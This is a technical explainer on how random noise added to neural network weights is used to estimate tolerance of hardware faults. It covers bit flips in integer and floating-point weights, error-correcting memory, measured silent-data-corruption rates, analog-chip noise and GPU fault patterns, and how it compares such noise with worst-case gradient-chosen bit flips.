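# Random Noise on Neural Network Weights as a Test for Hardware Faults, and How It Differs from Worst-Case Corruption

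## How stored weights become corrupted, and the two questions a test can ask

Adding random noise to a neural network's weights is a common way to estimate how the network will perform on faulty hardware. The weights, also called parameters, are the stored numbers that determine what a trained network computes. An engineer adds a small random number to each weight, measures how much worse the network performs, restores the original weights and repeats with new random numbers. The method takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a faulty chip. Its weakness is that a change no larger than the noise can do far more harm if an attacker chooses it or a single fault occurs in an unlucky place.

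### Weights, loss and gradient

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, and some language models have trillions.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If a weight's entry is 3, adding 0.001 to that weight raises the loss by about 0.003. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the gradient can move weights in the opposite direction, starting with those that have the largest entries.

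### How a computer stores a weight

Full-precision weights take up a lot of memory, so engineers often round them to 8-bit integers before putting a network to use, a procedure called quantization. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, set out a typical scheme. Each layer has its own quantization step, the gap between two neighbouring values that the format can store:

step = (largest weight in the layer) / 127

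The memory holds only the whole number of steps. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.125 becomes the integer 25. Computers usually write signed integers in a code called two's complement, in which eight bits b₇ to b₀ stand for

integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

so 25 is 00011001. Flipping the lowest bit gives 24, and the weight moves to 0.120. Flipping the highest bit gives 25 − 128 = −103, and the weight jumps to −0.515. No single flip can do more than that, because the top bit is worth 128 steps, roughly the size of the layer's largest weight.

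Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. They work like scientific notation in base two. The common 32-bit format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer E, and 23 mantissa bits that form an integer M:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2²³)

The same weight, 0.125, is 2⁻³, so E is 124 and M is 0. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight in the eighth decimal place, while flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to E and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

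| Format | Bit that flips | 0.125 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, step 0.005 | lowest | 0.120 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.005 | highest (sign) | −0.515 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest mantissa bit | 0.125000015 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest exponent bit | about 4.3 × 10³⁷ |

Trained weights fall in the range where this is most dangerous. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) found that the weights of three image classifiers were packed closely around zero. In numbers that small, the highest exponent bit is always 0, so a flip can only change it to 1. The next three exponent bits are almost always 1, and flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero, which usually does little harm. When the team flipped single sign or exponent bits in the weights of ResNet-50, a larger relative of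 ResNet-18, the top exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of the resulting misclassifications. Mantissa flips caused none.

Rakin and colleagues report that flipping that bit in a single randomly chosen weight wrecked a floating-point ResNet-18. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the chance is 1 in 16, because the format keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens only the mantissa.

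### What corrupts the bits

The classic cause of corrupted weights is a particle strike. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from traces of radioactive material, deposit charge in a circuit and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a soft error because it changes the data without damaging the hardware, so reloading the weights repairs it. But a program typically loads its weights into memory once and uses them for every input, so one flipped bit can affect thousands of predictions before the weights are reloaded.

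Fluctuations in voltage and temperature can also corrupt stored weights. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, list both alongside particle strikes, and argue that GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large networks, have become more exposed as transistors shrink and operating voltages fall. Lowering a memory's supply voltage saves energy, but weak cells may then fail to hold their bits. Other cells are defective from the factory or wear out with age, and their errors tend to recur in the same place.

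Sometimes a chip miscalculates even though its memory is sound. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Some miscalculated only in certain number formats, or only for inputs within certain ranges. Age played a large part, with 25% of the faults found in testing before deployment and 40% appearing about a year into service. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress from heavy computation, which gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

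A faulty arithmetic unit can still corrupt stored weights, because training writes the unit's results back into them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta. During a training run on about 32,000 GPUs, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and engineers traced the corruption to a faulty server.

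Finally, people can cause bit flips on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This lets an attacker alter data that the program has no permission to write. The attacker can also choose targets, whereas cosmic rays flip bits at random.

### What error-correcting memory does

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores a few extra check bits beside each block of data. When the processor reads the block, the hardware recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the hardware uses the mismatches to locate it and flips it back. Geissler and colleagues note that ECC typically cannot correct several flips in the same block. Chip designers often leave ECC out of parts of a system because it takes up chip area and adds computation. Rakin and colleagues also cite Rowhammer attacks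 that succeeded despite ECC.

ECC does not catch bad arithmetic. If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product with check bits that match it. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and the corruption on their defective GPUs, and they ruled out memory as its source. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from a second ByteDance team, describes an exception in which a value changed by a single bit while stored in GPU memory. ECC is designed to correct such errors, but no ECC alarm went off.

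### How often it happens

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions for the possible outcomes of a hardware fault from the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A fault is benign if it leaves the program's output unaffected, and corrected if a protection such as ECC repairs it. It is a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware flags it but cannot correct it. It is silent data corruption if the program produces a wrong result with no error signal.

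Published rates of silent corruption are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Chai and colleagues count any run in which a language model produces even one different token (a word or piece of a word). Geissler and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the fault and misclassifies after it, so their rates exclude errors that don't change the label.

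The newest figure from a large AI cluster comes from Lei and colleagues, who ran an online detector during 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training. It detected 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which led to a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the detector only sampled some operations. Detected incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as the operators removed faulty GPUs from service.

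Other operators describe a similar problem per chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million compute chips at Google cause silent corruption because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The number ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. AI chips already known to be defective produced a median of about one wrong output per 45 days of continuous checking. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Meta gives no time period for either rate, so the useful figure is the thousandfold ratio between them.

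Silent faults in a data centre typically come from a bad chip that makes repeated errors. Stray particles cause far fewer of them there, but matter more in satellites and in small devices whose memory has no ECC.

### Noise, and how to measure a change

Simulating hardware faults in software requires a fault model, which specifies which values change, how, and how often. The simplest fault model for stored weights flips each bit independently with probability p, called the bit error rate. An 8-bit ResNet-18 occupies about 93.5 million bits, so a bit error rate of one in a million flips about 94 bits per trial.

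Noise is a cruder fault model that ignores bits and adds a random number to each weight. Gaussian noise draws that number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Uniform noise draws it from the interval between −a and a, with every value equally likely. The draws for different weights are usually independent. Real faults can look different. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU, about half of the corrupted output values became zero, and the errors recurred at regular intervals in memory.

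Comparing two changes fairly requires a measure of size. Write δ for the list of changes, with one entry δᵢ for each weight. Two measures are standard:

- L2 length: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), the ordinary straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones.
- L-infinity size: the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any one weight.

Two changes with the same L2 length can have very different L-infinity sizes. Moving one weight by 1 gives an L2 length of 1 and an L-infinity size of 1. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each also gives an L2 length of 1, but an L-infinity size of only 0.001. A third measure, used for bit flips, is the number of flipped bits, which is a poor guide to distance. In the integer example above, one flip moved the weight by 0.005 and another moved it by 0.64.

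A limit on any of these quantities is called a budget. Two changes are comparable when they stay within the same budget, and the statement that a network "tolerates small changes to its weights" means very little without a stated budget.

### Two questions

With a fault model and a budget in hand, a tester can ask how often the network fails under faults that nobody chose. The answer is a probability. If w stands for the weights, L for the loss and t for the largest rise in loss that the tester will accept, the quantity is

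P[ L(w + δ) − L(w) > t ], with δ drawn at random from the fault model.

A tester can also ask whether any change within the budget makes the network fail. Here the answer depends on a maximum:

max L(w + δ), over every δ whose size is at most the budget ε.

The δ that reaches this maximum is the worst-case change, or adversarial corruption. The second formula has no fault model because it considers every change within the budget, however unlikely.

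Which quantity matters depends on what threatens the weights. A satellite operator worried about radiation needs the probability of failure, because cosmic rays strike at random. A company whose model shares a server with other people's programs needs the maximum damage, because an attacker could use Rowhammer to target particular bits. For a large fleet, the probability is still the right quantity, since nobody is choosing the faults. But with enough machines running for long enough, a failure that only one fault in a million causes will eventually occur, so the tester needs to know about rare outcomes as well as typical ones.

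A random test is a set of trials, each with a fresh draw from the fault model. It estimates the probability directly but gives only a lower bound on the maximum harm. The worst result in a thousand trials proves that a change at least that harmful exists, but there may be a much worse one that the trials missed.

The two questions can have very different answers. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. When they used the gradient to choose which bits to flip in the same network, 13 flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The network's 93.5 million bits contain roughly 10⁹⁴ different sets of 13, so destructive sets can be far too rare for random trials to hit but still easy to find with the gradient.

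## Deciding whether noise resembles the fault

A random test can estimate a network's failure rate only if its changes resemble the faults of the real hardware. Gaussian noise moves every weight a little. Some chips alter their stored weights in almost exactly this way, while others ruin a few weights and leave the rest intact. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of fault the hardware produces before choosing the noise.

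### Analog chips and Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has its firmest physical basis in analog in-memory computing, where a chip multiplies numbers inside the memory that stores them. The chip stores each weight as a device's conductance, or how easily current flows through it. The devices may be flash cells or memristive devices, such as phase-change memory and resistive RAM, whose resistance the chip can program. The chip applies a layer's inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of these devices. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, the currents in each column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. This saves the energy that other processors use to move weights, but no device holds exactly the right conductance.

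*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that stay fixed from those that vary while the network runs. Programming noise is the error left after the chip writes a conductance, then reads it back and adjusts it towards the target several times. This error stays fixed until the next reprogramming. Read noise differs from one reading to the next. Drift is a slow fall in conductance, most noticeable in phase-change memory.

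A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is a natural model for such errors because the sum of many small, independent disturbances tends towards one. In *Improving Noise Tolerance of Mixed-Signal Neural Networks*, Klachko, Mahmoodi and Strukov (2019) modelled the noise in a flash-based chip. The main random disturbance at high speed was shot noise, which arises because a current consists of separate electrons. Its variance grows with the current, and the variances of all the devices in a column add up. They therefore added Gaussian noise to each column's total, with a variance that rose with the inputs and the sizes of the weights. *Mixed-precision training of deep neural networks using computational memory* (2017) also models the read noise of phase-change devices as Gaussian, with zero mean and a standard deviation taken from measurements.

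The harder choice is how the noise should depend on the weight. Büchel and colleagues trained their models with the same spread for every weight in a channel, the group of weights that feeds one output:

noisy weight = w + γ × (largest |w| in the channel) × z

Here z is a standard Gaussian draw and γ is about 0.02. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, let the spread grow with the weight instead:

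standard deviation = k|w| + b

The two rules treat small weights differently. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, every weight gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is ten times the size of a weight of 0.001. If k is 0.02 and b is zero, the noise on that small weight has a standard deviation of only 0.00002. Most trained weights are small, so the choice of rule can decide the result of the test. Büchel and colleagues' reference, a phase-change chip, falls between the two. Larger conductances had more noise, but the noise never fell to zero, so small weights had the most noise relative to their size.

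Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) write in *Walking Noise* that it is still debated whether additive noise (equally strong for all values) or multiplicative noise (proportional to the value) dominates in a given analog technology. They tested both types on the outputs of layers. Under multiplicative noise, some networks with easy tasks learned to represent information internally in two-valued form and became extremely robust. Under additive noise, the networks tended to learn larger weights, which made the noise smaller relative to the signal. A tester who picks the wrong type may therefore credit a network with a defence that won't work on the actual chip.

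Measurements can show whether noise resembles the faults on a particular chip. Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to errors recorded on flash-based analog chips and compared the distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.003 for the fitted model and 0.246 for an uncalibrated Gaussian. Both models were based on a Gaussian, so the improvement came from fitting it to the hardware. But the comparison pooled all the errors into one histogram, so it tested their sizes and not whether they clustered.

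How a network's weights are mapped onto the chip also matters. An array typically uses one scale to convert weights into conductances, and its largest weight sets that scale. A few unusually large weights confine the rest to a small part of the conductance range, so the same conductance error causes a larger error in the weight. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated an image classifier, ViT-B/16, on resistive RAM one day after programming, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. They then rewrote each layer to compute the same function with fewer extreme values, and accuracy recovered to 82.9%. Part of the loss came from the six-bit converters, and noise on the weights would not have reproduced that part.

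### From the 1990s to analog language models

Adding noise to weights is a much older practice than these chips. In the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards added it while training small networks, with inaccurate analog circuits in mind (*Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*). They drew the noise uniformly from a range proportional to each weight. At the 40% level, a weight of 1 could take any value between 0.6 and 1.4, and the noise shrank to 1% as training converged.

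They also worked out why this should help. Take a network with one output o, a target y and an error E = ½(o − y)². If each weight wᵢ receives independent noise with a standard deviation of s times its size, then for small s the average error is approximately

E + (s²/2) × Σ wᵢ² [ (∂o/∂wᵢ)² + (o − y) ∂²o/∂wᵢ² ]

The first term in the brackets is large when the output depends heavily on a few big weights. Training that lowers the average error therefore spreads this dependence over many weights, so losing any one of them matters less. The second term shrinks as the output approaches its target. Murray and Edwards acknowledged that the approximation was no longer accurate at 40% noise.

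To test the prediction, they trained 35 networks at each of five noise levels on two tasks, recognizing letters and spotting eyes in photographs of faces. They then deleted up to a quarter of the weights at random. The networks trained with more noise lost accuracy more slowly. Deleting a weight is very different from changing it slightly, so this was early evidence that training with noise can help against faults that don't resemble the noise. The deletions were still random, though, rather than chosen to do the most damage.

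Klachko and colleagues describe later work by the same pair as one of the first attempts to simulate a chip's own noise during training. Work on phase-change hardware later revived the idea, and *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) cites the pair's 1994 paper. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier analog studies mostly covered small image, speech and text networks, and those on large language models used models of at most one to three billion parameters.

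Büchel and colleagues worked at the top of that range, applying noise modelled on a real 64-core phase-change chip to Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model. Its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 62.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%. Retraining with Gaussian noise and a limit on the size of weights raised the average under noise to 66.2%.

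In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta simulated language models of up to 14 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues ran the main matrix multiplications of 8-billion-parameter models on a cluster of 16 analog chips. The GSM8K score of Llama-3, which writes its answer one token at a time, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The score of LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a masked text in several rounds, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. Experiments by Feng's team suggest that LLaDA benefits from postponing uncertain tokens until it has more context, whereas a wrong token in Llama-3's answer affects everything after it.

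### Rounding, tolerances and uniform noise

Uniform noise suits errors that are equally likely to take any value within a fixed limit. Rounding is the usual example. If the quantization step is 0.005, rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most 0.0025 in either direction. Gaussian noise with a similar spread would sometimes move a weight further than that.

The same reasoning applies to a component whose value the manufacturer or the programming circuit can set only to within a tolerance. Klachko and colleagues could set the current through a flash cell to within 0.1 nanoamperes, so they simulated programming error as a uniform draw from that window. The damage depended on the window's size relative to the weights. At a maximum current of 1 nanoampere, programming error reduced accuracy by 27 percentage points when the largest weight was 0.05, but by only 0.6 points when it was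 1.

Unlike both kinds of noise, rounding is predictable. The same weight always rounds to the same value, so a tester who knows the number format can round the weights and measure the result directly. Uniform noise is useful mainly before anyone has chosen the format.

A model's tolerance of rounding also doesn't reliably predict its tolerance of hardware noise. Büchel and colleagues tested a version of Phi-3-mini compressed to 4-bit weights with a method called SpinQuant. It averaged 63.3% on the nine benchmarks, not far below the original, but dropped to 28.7% when they added the phase-change noise. The uncompressed model still averaged 62.0% with the noise. Compression methods of this kind choose rounded values that keep each layer's output accurate, and random errors undo the benefit of that choice.

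### Bit flips and dead cells

Digital memory needs a different model because its errors leave most weights unchanged. If each bit of an 8-bit weight flips with a probability of 0.1%, 99.2% of the weights stay the same. The rest change by anywhere from one quantization step to 128 or more. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) plotted weights before and after such errors and stressed how much the pattern differs from Gaussian noise or small bounded changes.

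One case that has been studied is memory running below its safe voltage. Designers accept some errors because tolerating a bit error rate of 1% can cut the memory's energy use by about 30%. The weak cells come from small variations in manufacturing, so their positions are roughly random, and independent bit flips are a reasonable starting model. However, the errors recur in the same cells, and a cell that fails at one voltage will usually fail at every lower voltage too. A realistic trial therefore draws one set of bad cells for a simulated chip and keeps it.

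A dead cell needs a stuck-at model, in which the bit always reads as 0 or always reads as 1. Unlike a flip, this fault has no effect if the stored bit already has that value. The highest exponent bit of a floating-point weight is normally 0, so a cell stuck at 0 there is harmless, while a cell stuck at 1 severely corrupts the weight. A tester who simulates every dead cell as a flip will overestimate the harm from cells stuck at 0 in that bit.

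In an analog array, a device stuck at zero conductance removes its weight from the calculation, much as Murray and Edwards did when they deleted weights. Some dead cells never affect the network because operators work around them. In the cluster Feng and colleagues used, software moves weights from defective columns to spare ones before the model runs, so simulating those columns as faulty would overstate the damage.

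### What GPU faults look like

Independent single-bit flips are also the standard model for faults in GPUs, but the evidence supports the model less well there. In May 2026, Tung and colleagues published the most detailed study of GPU error patterns so far. They simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, forced one point in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. They repeated this for many fault locations, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption. These runs produced about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per run.

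Zeros made up 50.7% of the wrong values, and ordinary-looking numbers with one or more flipped bits made up 48.3%. Only 1.0% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", an undefined result), so software that screens for those values would miss almost all the errors. Among the ordinary-looking errors, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, whichever part of the chip was faulty. Tung and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of CPUs, in which single-bit flips made up 72–98% of the errors. Higher bits also flipped less often, and the exponent was the least affected part of a floating-point number.

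A test that flips bits uniformly at random changes the dangerous exponent bits more often than these faults did, but it corrupts far fewer values at a time.

The share of zeros is a percentage of corrupted values, not of faults, so a fault that wiped out a large block of output weighed more than one that altered a few numbers. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks. The output memory was also initially filled with zeros, so a calculation that never ran left zeros behind. In a program that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave old data instead.

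Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues had earlier exposed two generations of NVIDIA GPUs to neutron beams in Britain and the United States (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years under natural conditions. They kept the error rate below one per thousand program runs, so that each error almost certainly came from a single particle. Even so, most errors in a matrix multiplication affected more than one element of the result. The wrong values often formed a line or a rectangle, because a particle that disturbs the scheduling circuits can corrupt the work of many threads. Error correction removed most of the single-element errors and lines but left the rectangles, which are more harmful.

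The team then tried to reproduce these results in software with YOLOv3, a network that detects objects in images. They injected 2,000 faults for each fault model and counted critical errors, which change what the network detects. A mixture of fault models produced critical errors at close to the rate in the beam. The mixture included single-bit flips, random replacement values, and faults that hit all 32 threads of a warp, the group of threads that a GPU runs together. Single-bit flips alone gave a rate 3.5 times lower than the mixture in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times lower in 32-bit arithmetic. The agreement with the beam is somewhat weaker evidence because the team injected faults only while processing images that had already produced critical errors there.

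Both studies concern values that a GPU computes, and neither measured weights in main memory. They are strong evidence against using weight noise or single bit flips to represent faulty arithmetic. They provide little evidence about faults in which a particle flips a bit of a stored weight, and a random flip remains the natural model for those faults.

### What the assumption of independence leaves out

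Noise tests usually draw a separate random number for every weight. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies inputs xⱼ by weights and adds up the products. If each weight is off by δⱼ, the total is off by Σ δⱼxⱼ. When the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

σ × √(Σ xⱼ²)

If a single cause shifts every weight by the same δ, the error is

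δ × Σ xⱼ

With 1,000 inputs all equal to 1, independent weight errors of 0.01 change the total by about 0.3, while a shared error of 0.01 changes it by 10. If half the inputs were −1, the shared error would cancel out. Independent noise can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a shared fault.

Shared faults are common in analog hardware. Karfakis and Gupta point out that an inaccurate reference signal can add the same error to every column of an array, and that drift in phase-change memory weakens all of an array's outputs together. A single correction factor can repair much of the drift, but it can't remove independent noise. In *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Duque, Freire and colleagues list temperature, supply voltage and laser power in optical chips as shared causes. They added noise to the outputs of a layer's units instead of to the weights, and noticed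 that a shared disturbance cancels in the next layer if each unit's incoming weights sum to zero. When they trained networks towards that condition, shared noise had no visible effect on accuracy in two image tasks. This defence works only if the errors are equal, so it doesn't protect against independent ones.

In digital memory, faults can cluster in columns. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from two chips, one with errors scattered across the memory and one with errors concentrated in particular columns. Depending on how the weights are laid out in memory, a faulty column could affect the same bit position in many weights, perhaps the sign bit. Independent bit flips at the same rate would almost never produce this pattern.

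Error correction typically repairs only one flipped bit per word, the block of bits that memory reads at once, so it matters whether flips cluster within a word. If flips are independent and occur at a rate of one in a million, only about one faulty 64-bit word in 32,000 contains two or more. But if one particle strike in a hundred flips two neighbouring bits of the same word, the share of faults that error correction can't repair is over 300 times as high. At the much higher error rates of low-voltage memory, even independent flips often land in the same word. Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors when the bit error rate is 1%.

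On GPUs, the clusters of errors follow the arrangement of threads. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, the errors were spaced two, four, eight or sixteen positions apart, depending on which unit was faulty. In Meta's training run, 32 neighbouring weights jumped together. A warp also has 32 threads, so the cause may be similar, but the match doesn't prove it.

Errors can also be correlated over time. A programming error stays the same for every question the model answers, so Feng and colleagues drew one set of errors for each simulated chip and kept it throughout a benchmark. Redrawing the noise for every question would simulate read noise instead. The average score might be similar, but the differences between chips would largely disappear. Those differences matter to a buyer who gets one of the worse chips. Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score varied by about 8 percentage points around its mean of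 58.5% across the ten chips that Büchel and colleagues simulated.

### Why engineers use noise anyway

The realistic alternatives to noise are slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that simulating a GPU's circuits through a single set of matrix-multiplication tests would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. Adding noise takes almost no time by comparison and requires no knowledge of the circuits, which manufacturers often keep secret and which may not exist yet when someone designs the network.

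Noise is also convenient mathematically. If a noisy weight equals w + σz and z stays fixed, the network's loss normally changes smoothly with w and σ. The tester can then compute a gradient and use it to train the network or find the most sensitive layers. A bit flip changes a weight in a single jump, so there is no comparable gradient between the original value and the flipped one.

A detailed model of one chip's errors can be too specific. Stutz and colleagues found that networks trained on the measured errors of one memory did not generalize well to other memories or voltages, whereas networks trained with random bit errors did. Büchel and colleagues chose generic Gaussian noise because the noise differs from one analog chip to another.

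It is less clear how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained with a generic noise model. Klachko and colleagues trained networks with several simple kinds of noise and tested them all with the accurate model of their chip. Training with the accurate model worked best, and even a 20% error in its variance lowered accuracy. Büchel and colleagues found almost no difference, with Phi-3-mini averaging 65.96% after training with constant Gaussian noise and 65.95% with noise closer to that of the real hardware. The two teams used different chips and networks and added the noise in different places, so neither result settles the question for other hardware.

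But both teams tested their trained networks with noise modelled on the hardware. This is sensible, because crude noise can make a network sturdier when used in training and still give the wrong failure rate when used in a test. Generic noise is more reliable for comparing networks than for estimating their failure rates. When Büchel and colleagues replaced the phase-change noise with plain Gaussian noise at various strengths, their retrained models still did best overall, although a compressed version of a smaller Llama model moved slightly ahead of the original in robustness.

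The table matches each fault with a suitable random model and gives the main error a tester introduces by instead adding independent Gaussian noise of constant spread to the weights.

| Fault | Suitable random model | Main error of the Gaussian substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error in an analog chip | Gaussian noise with a measured spread, drawn once per simulated chip | Wrong balance between small and large weights |
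| Read noise in an analog chip | Gaussian noise with a measured spread, redrawn at each reading | Ignores how the noise varies with the signal |
| Drift or a faulty shared reference | A common factor or offset for the array, plus Gaussian noise | Lets errors cancel that in reality act together |
| Rounding | The actual rounding, or uniform noise of up to half a step | Moves some weights further than rounding can |
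| Low-voltage memory | Independent bit flips, fixed for each simulated chip; clustered if measurements show columns | Moves every weight a little instead of a few weights a lot |
| Dead memory cell | Bit stuck at 0 or stuck at 1 | Ignores the stored bit, which decides whether anything changes |
| Particle strike on a stored weight | One flip, or a few neighbouring flips, per trial | Misses the enormous values that an exponent flip can produce |
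| Faulty GPU logic | Zeros and multi-bit errors in computed values, repeated at regular intervals | Disturbs the weights instead of the results, with no zeros or clusters |

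## Setting the size of the noise

A tester using noise has to choose its standard deviation. Hardware engineers usually describe a faulty memory by its bit error rate, p, so the tester has to convert p into a standard deviation. For integer weights, this takes a few lines of algebra and gives noise with the same average size as the errors caused by bit flips. However, noise of that size often doesn't do the same damage as the flips.

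### From a bit error rate to a standard deviation

A quantized weight is w = qD, where q is the stored 8-bit integer and D is the quantization step. In two's complement, flipping a bit with place value V (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and −128 for the sign bit) adds V to q if the bit was 0 and subtracts V if it was 1.

Each bit flips with probability p, so the variance of the error it causes is p(1 − p)V². The flips are independent, which means the variances add up:

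variance = p(1 − p) × (1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²) × D² = p(1 − p) × 21,845 × D²

The sign bit alone contributes 16,384 of the 21,845, or 75%. The lowest four bits together contribute less than half a percent.

The mean error is p times the place values of the bits that are 0, minus p times the place values of the bits that are 1. All eight place values add up to −1, and those of the bits that are 1 add up to q, so the others add up to −1 − q. This gives

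mean = p × (−1 − 2q) × D = −2pw − pD

Apart from a tiny offset, the average error is −2p times the weight, so random flips shrink weights by 0.02% on average when the bit error rate p is 0.0001.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive both results for integers of any width in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. They warn that the mean error could hurt wide layers, because it can grow in proportion to a neuron's number of inputs, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. This matters little for 8-bit weights. The −2pw part shrinks the neuron's total by a fraction 2p. Even at a bit error rate of 1%, the offset would not be as large as the random part until a neuron had about two million equal inputs.

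At p = 0.0001 the variance is 2.18 D², so the matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1.5 steps. Since D is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, the same result can take a handier form:

σ ≈ 1.16 × √p × (largest weight in the layer)

That is 1.2% of the largest weight at p = 0.0001 and 12% at p = 0.01.

The number of bits per weight hardly affects this formula. With B bits, 21,845 becomes (4ᴮ − 1)/3, which roughly quadruples with each extra bit, but each extra bit also halves the step, so the two effects cancel. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, reach the same conclusion by counting flips. A 16-bit integer has twice as many bits that can flip as an 8-bit one, but its typical flip is smaller by a factor of √2. In their simulations of two image classifiers, VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, at a bit error rate of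 one in a million, the output error was about the same in both formats.

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more robust. Their formula supports this if the error is measured in steps, but covering the same range of weights with fewer bits makes each step larger. They do report experiments in which lower precision helped, so something other than the size of the error may explain the improvement.

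The effect of a given bit error rate depends heavily on the range that the integers cover. Huang and colleagues point to two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of one in ten million, while in the other it held up until about one in a hundred thousand. They attribute this hundredfold gap mainly to different quantization settings. In their own simulations, the output error rose almost in proportion to the range, while accuracy without faults stayed steady across a wide choice of ranges. A tester therefore needs to know both the bit error rate and the quantization step to set the noise level.

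### Equal variance, unequal errors

In an 8-bit ResNet-18 with a bit-flip probability of p = 0.0001, bit flips change about 9,400 weights, or 0.08%, and about 1,200 of these jump by 128 steps. Gaussian noise with about the same L2 length changes nearly all 11.7 million weights, usually by a step or two, and the largest change is typically about 8 steps. The L-infinity size of the bit-flip change is therefore about 16 times that of the Gaussian noise.

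Kurtosis puts a number on this difference. It is the average fourth power of the error (measured from its mean), divided by the square of the variance, so rare large errors raise it steeply. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. For 8-bit flips at small p,

kurtosis ≈ p × (1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 128⁴) / (p × 21,845)² ≈ 0.6 / p

At p = 0.0001 that is about 6,000.

The difference matters less than this suggests, because each neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent errors is close to Gaussian even if the individual errors are not. When a neuron has n inputs of equal size, the amount by which the kurtosis exceeds 3 is divided by n, leaving about 0.6/(np).

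The table works this out for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, a common width in language models.

| 4,096 equal inputs | p = 1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flipped bits | 328 | 3.3 |
| Average number of flipped sign bits | 41 | 0.4 |
| Chance that no sign bit flips | practically zero | 66% |
| Kurtosis of the neuron's error | 3.01 | 4.5 |

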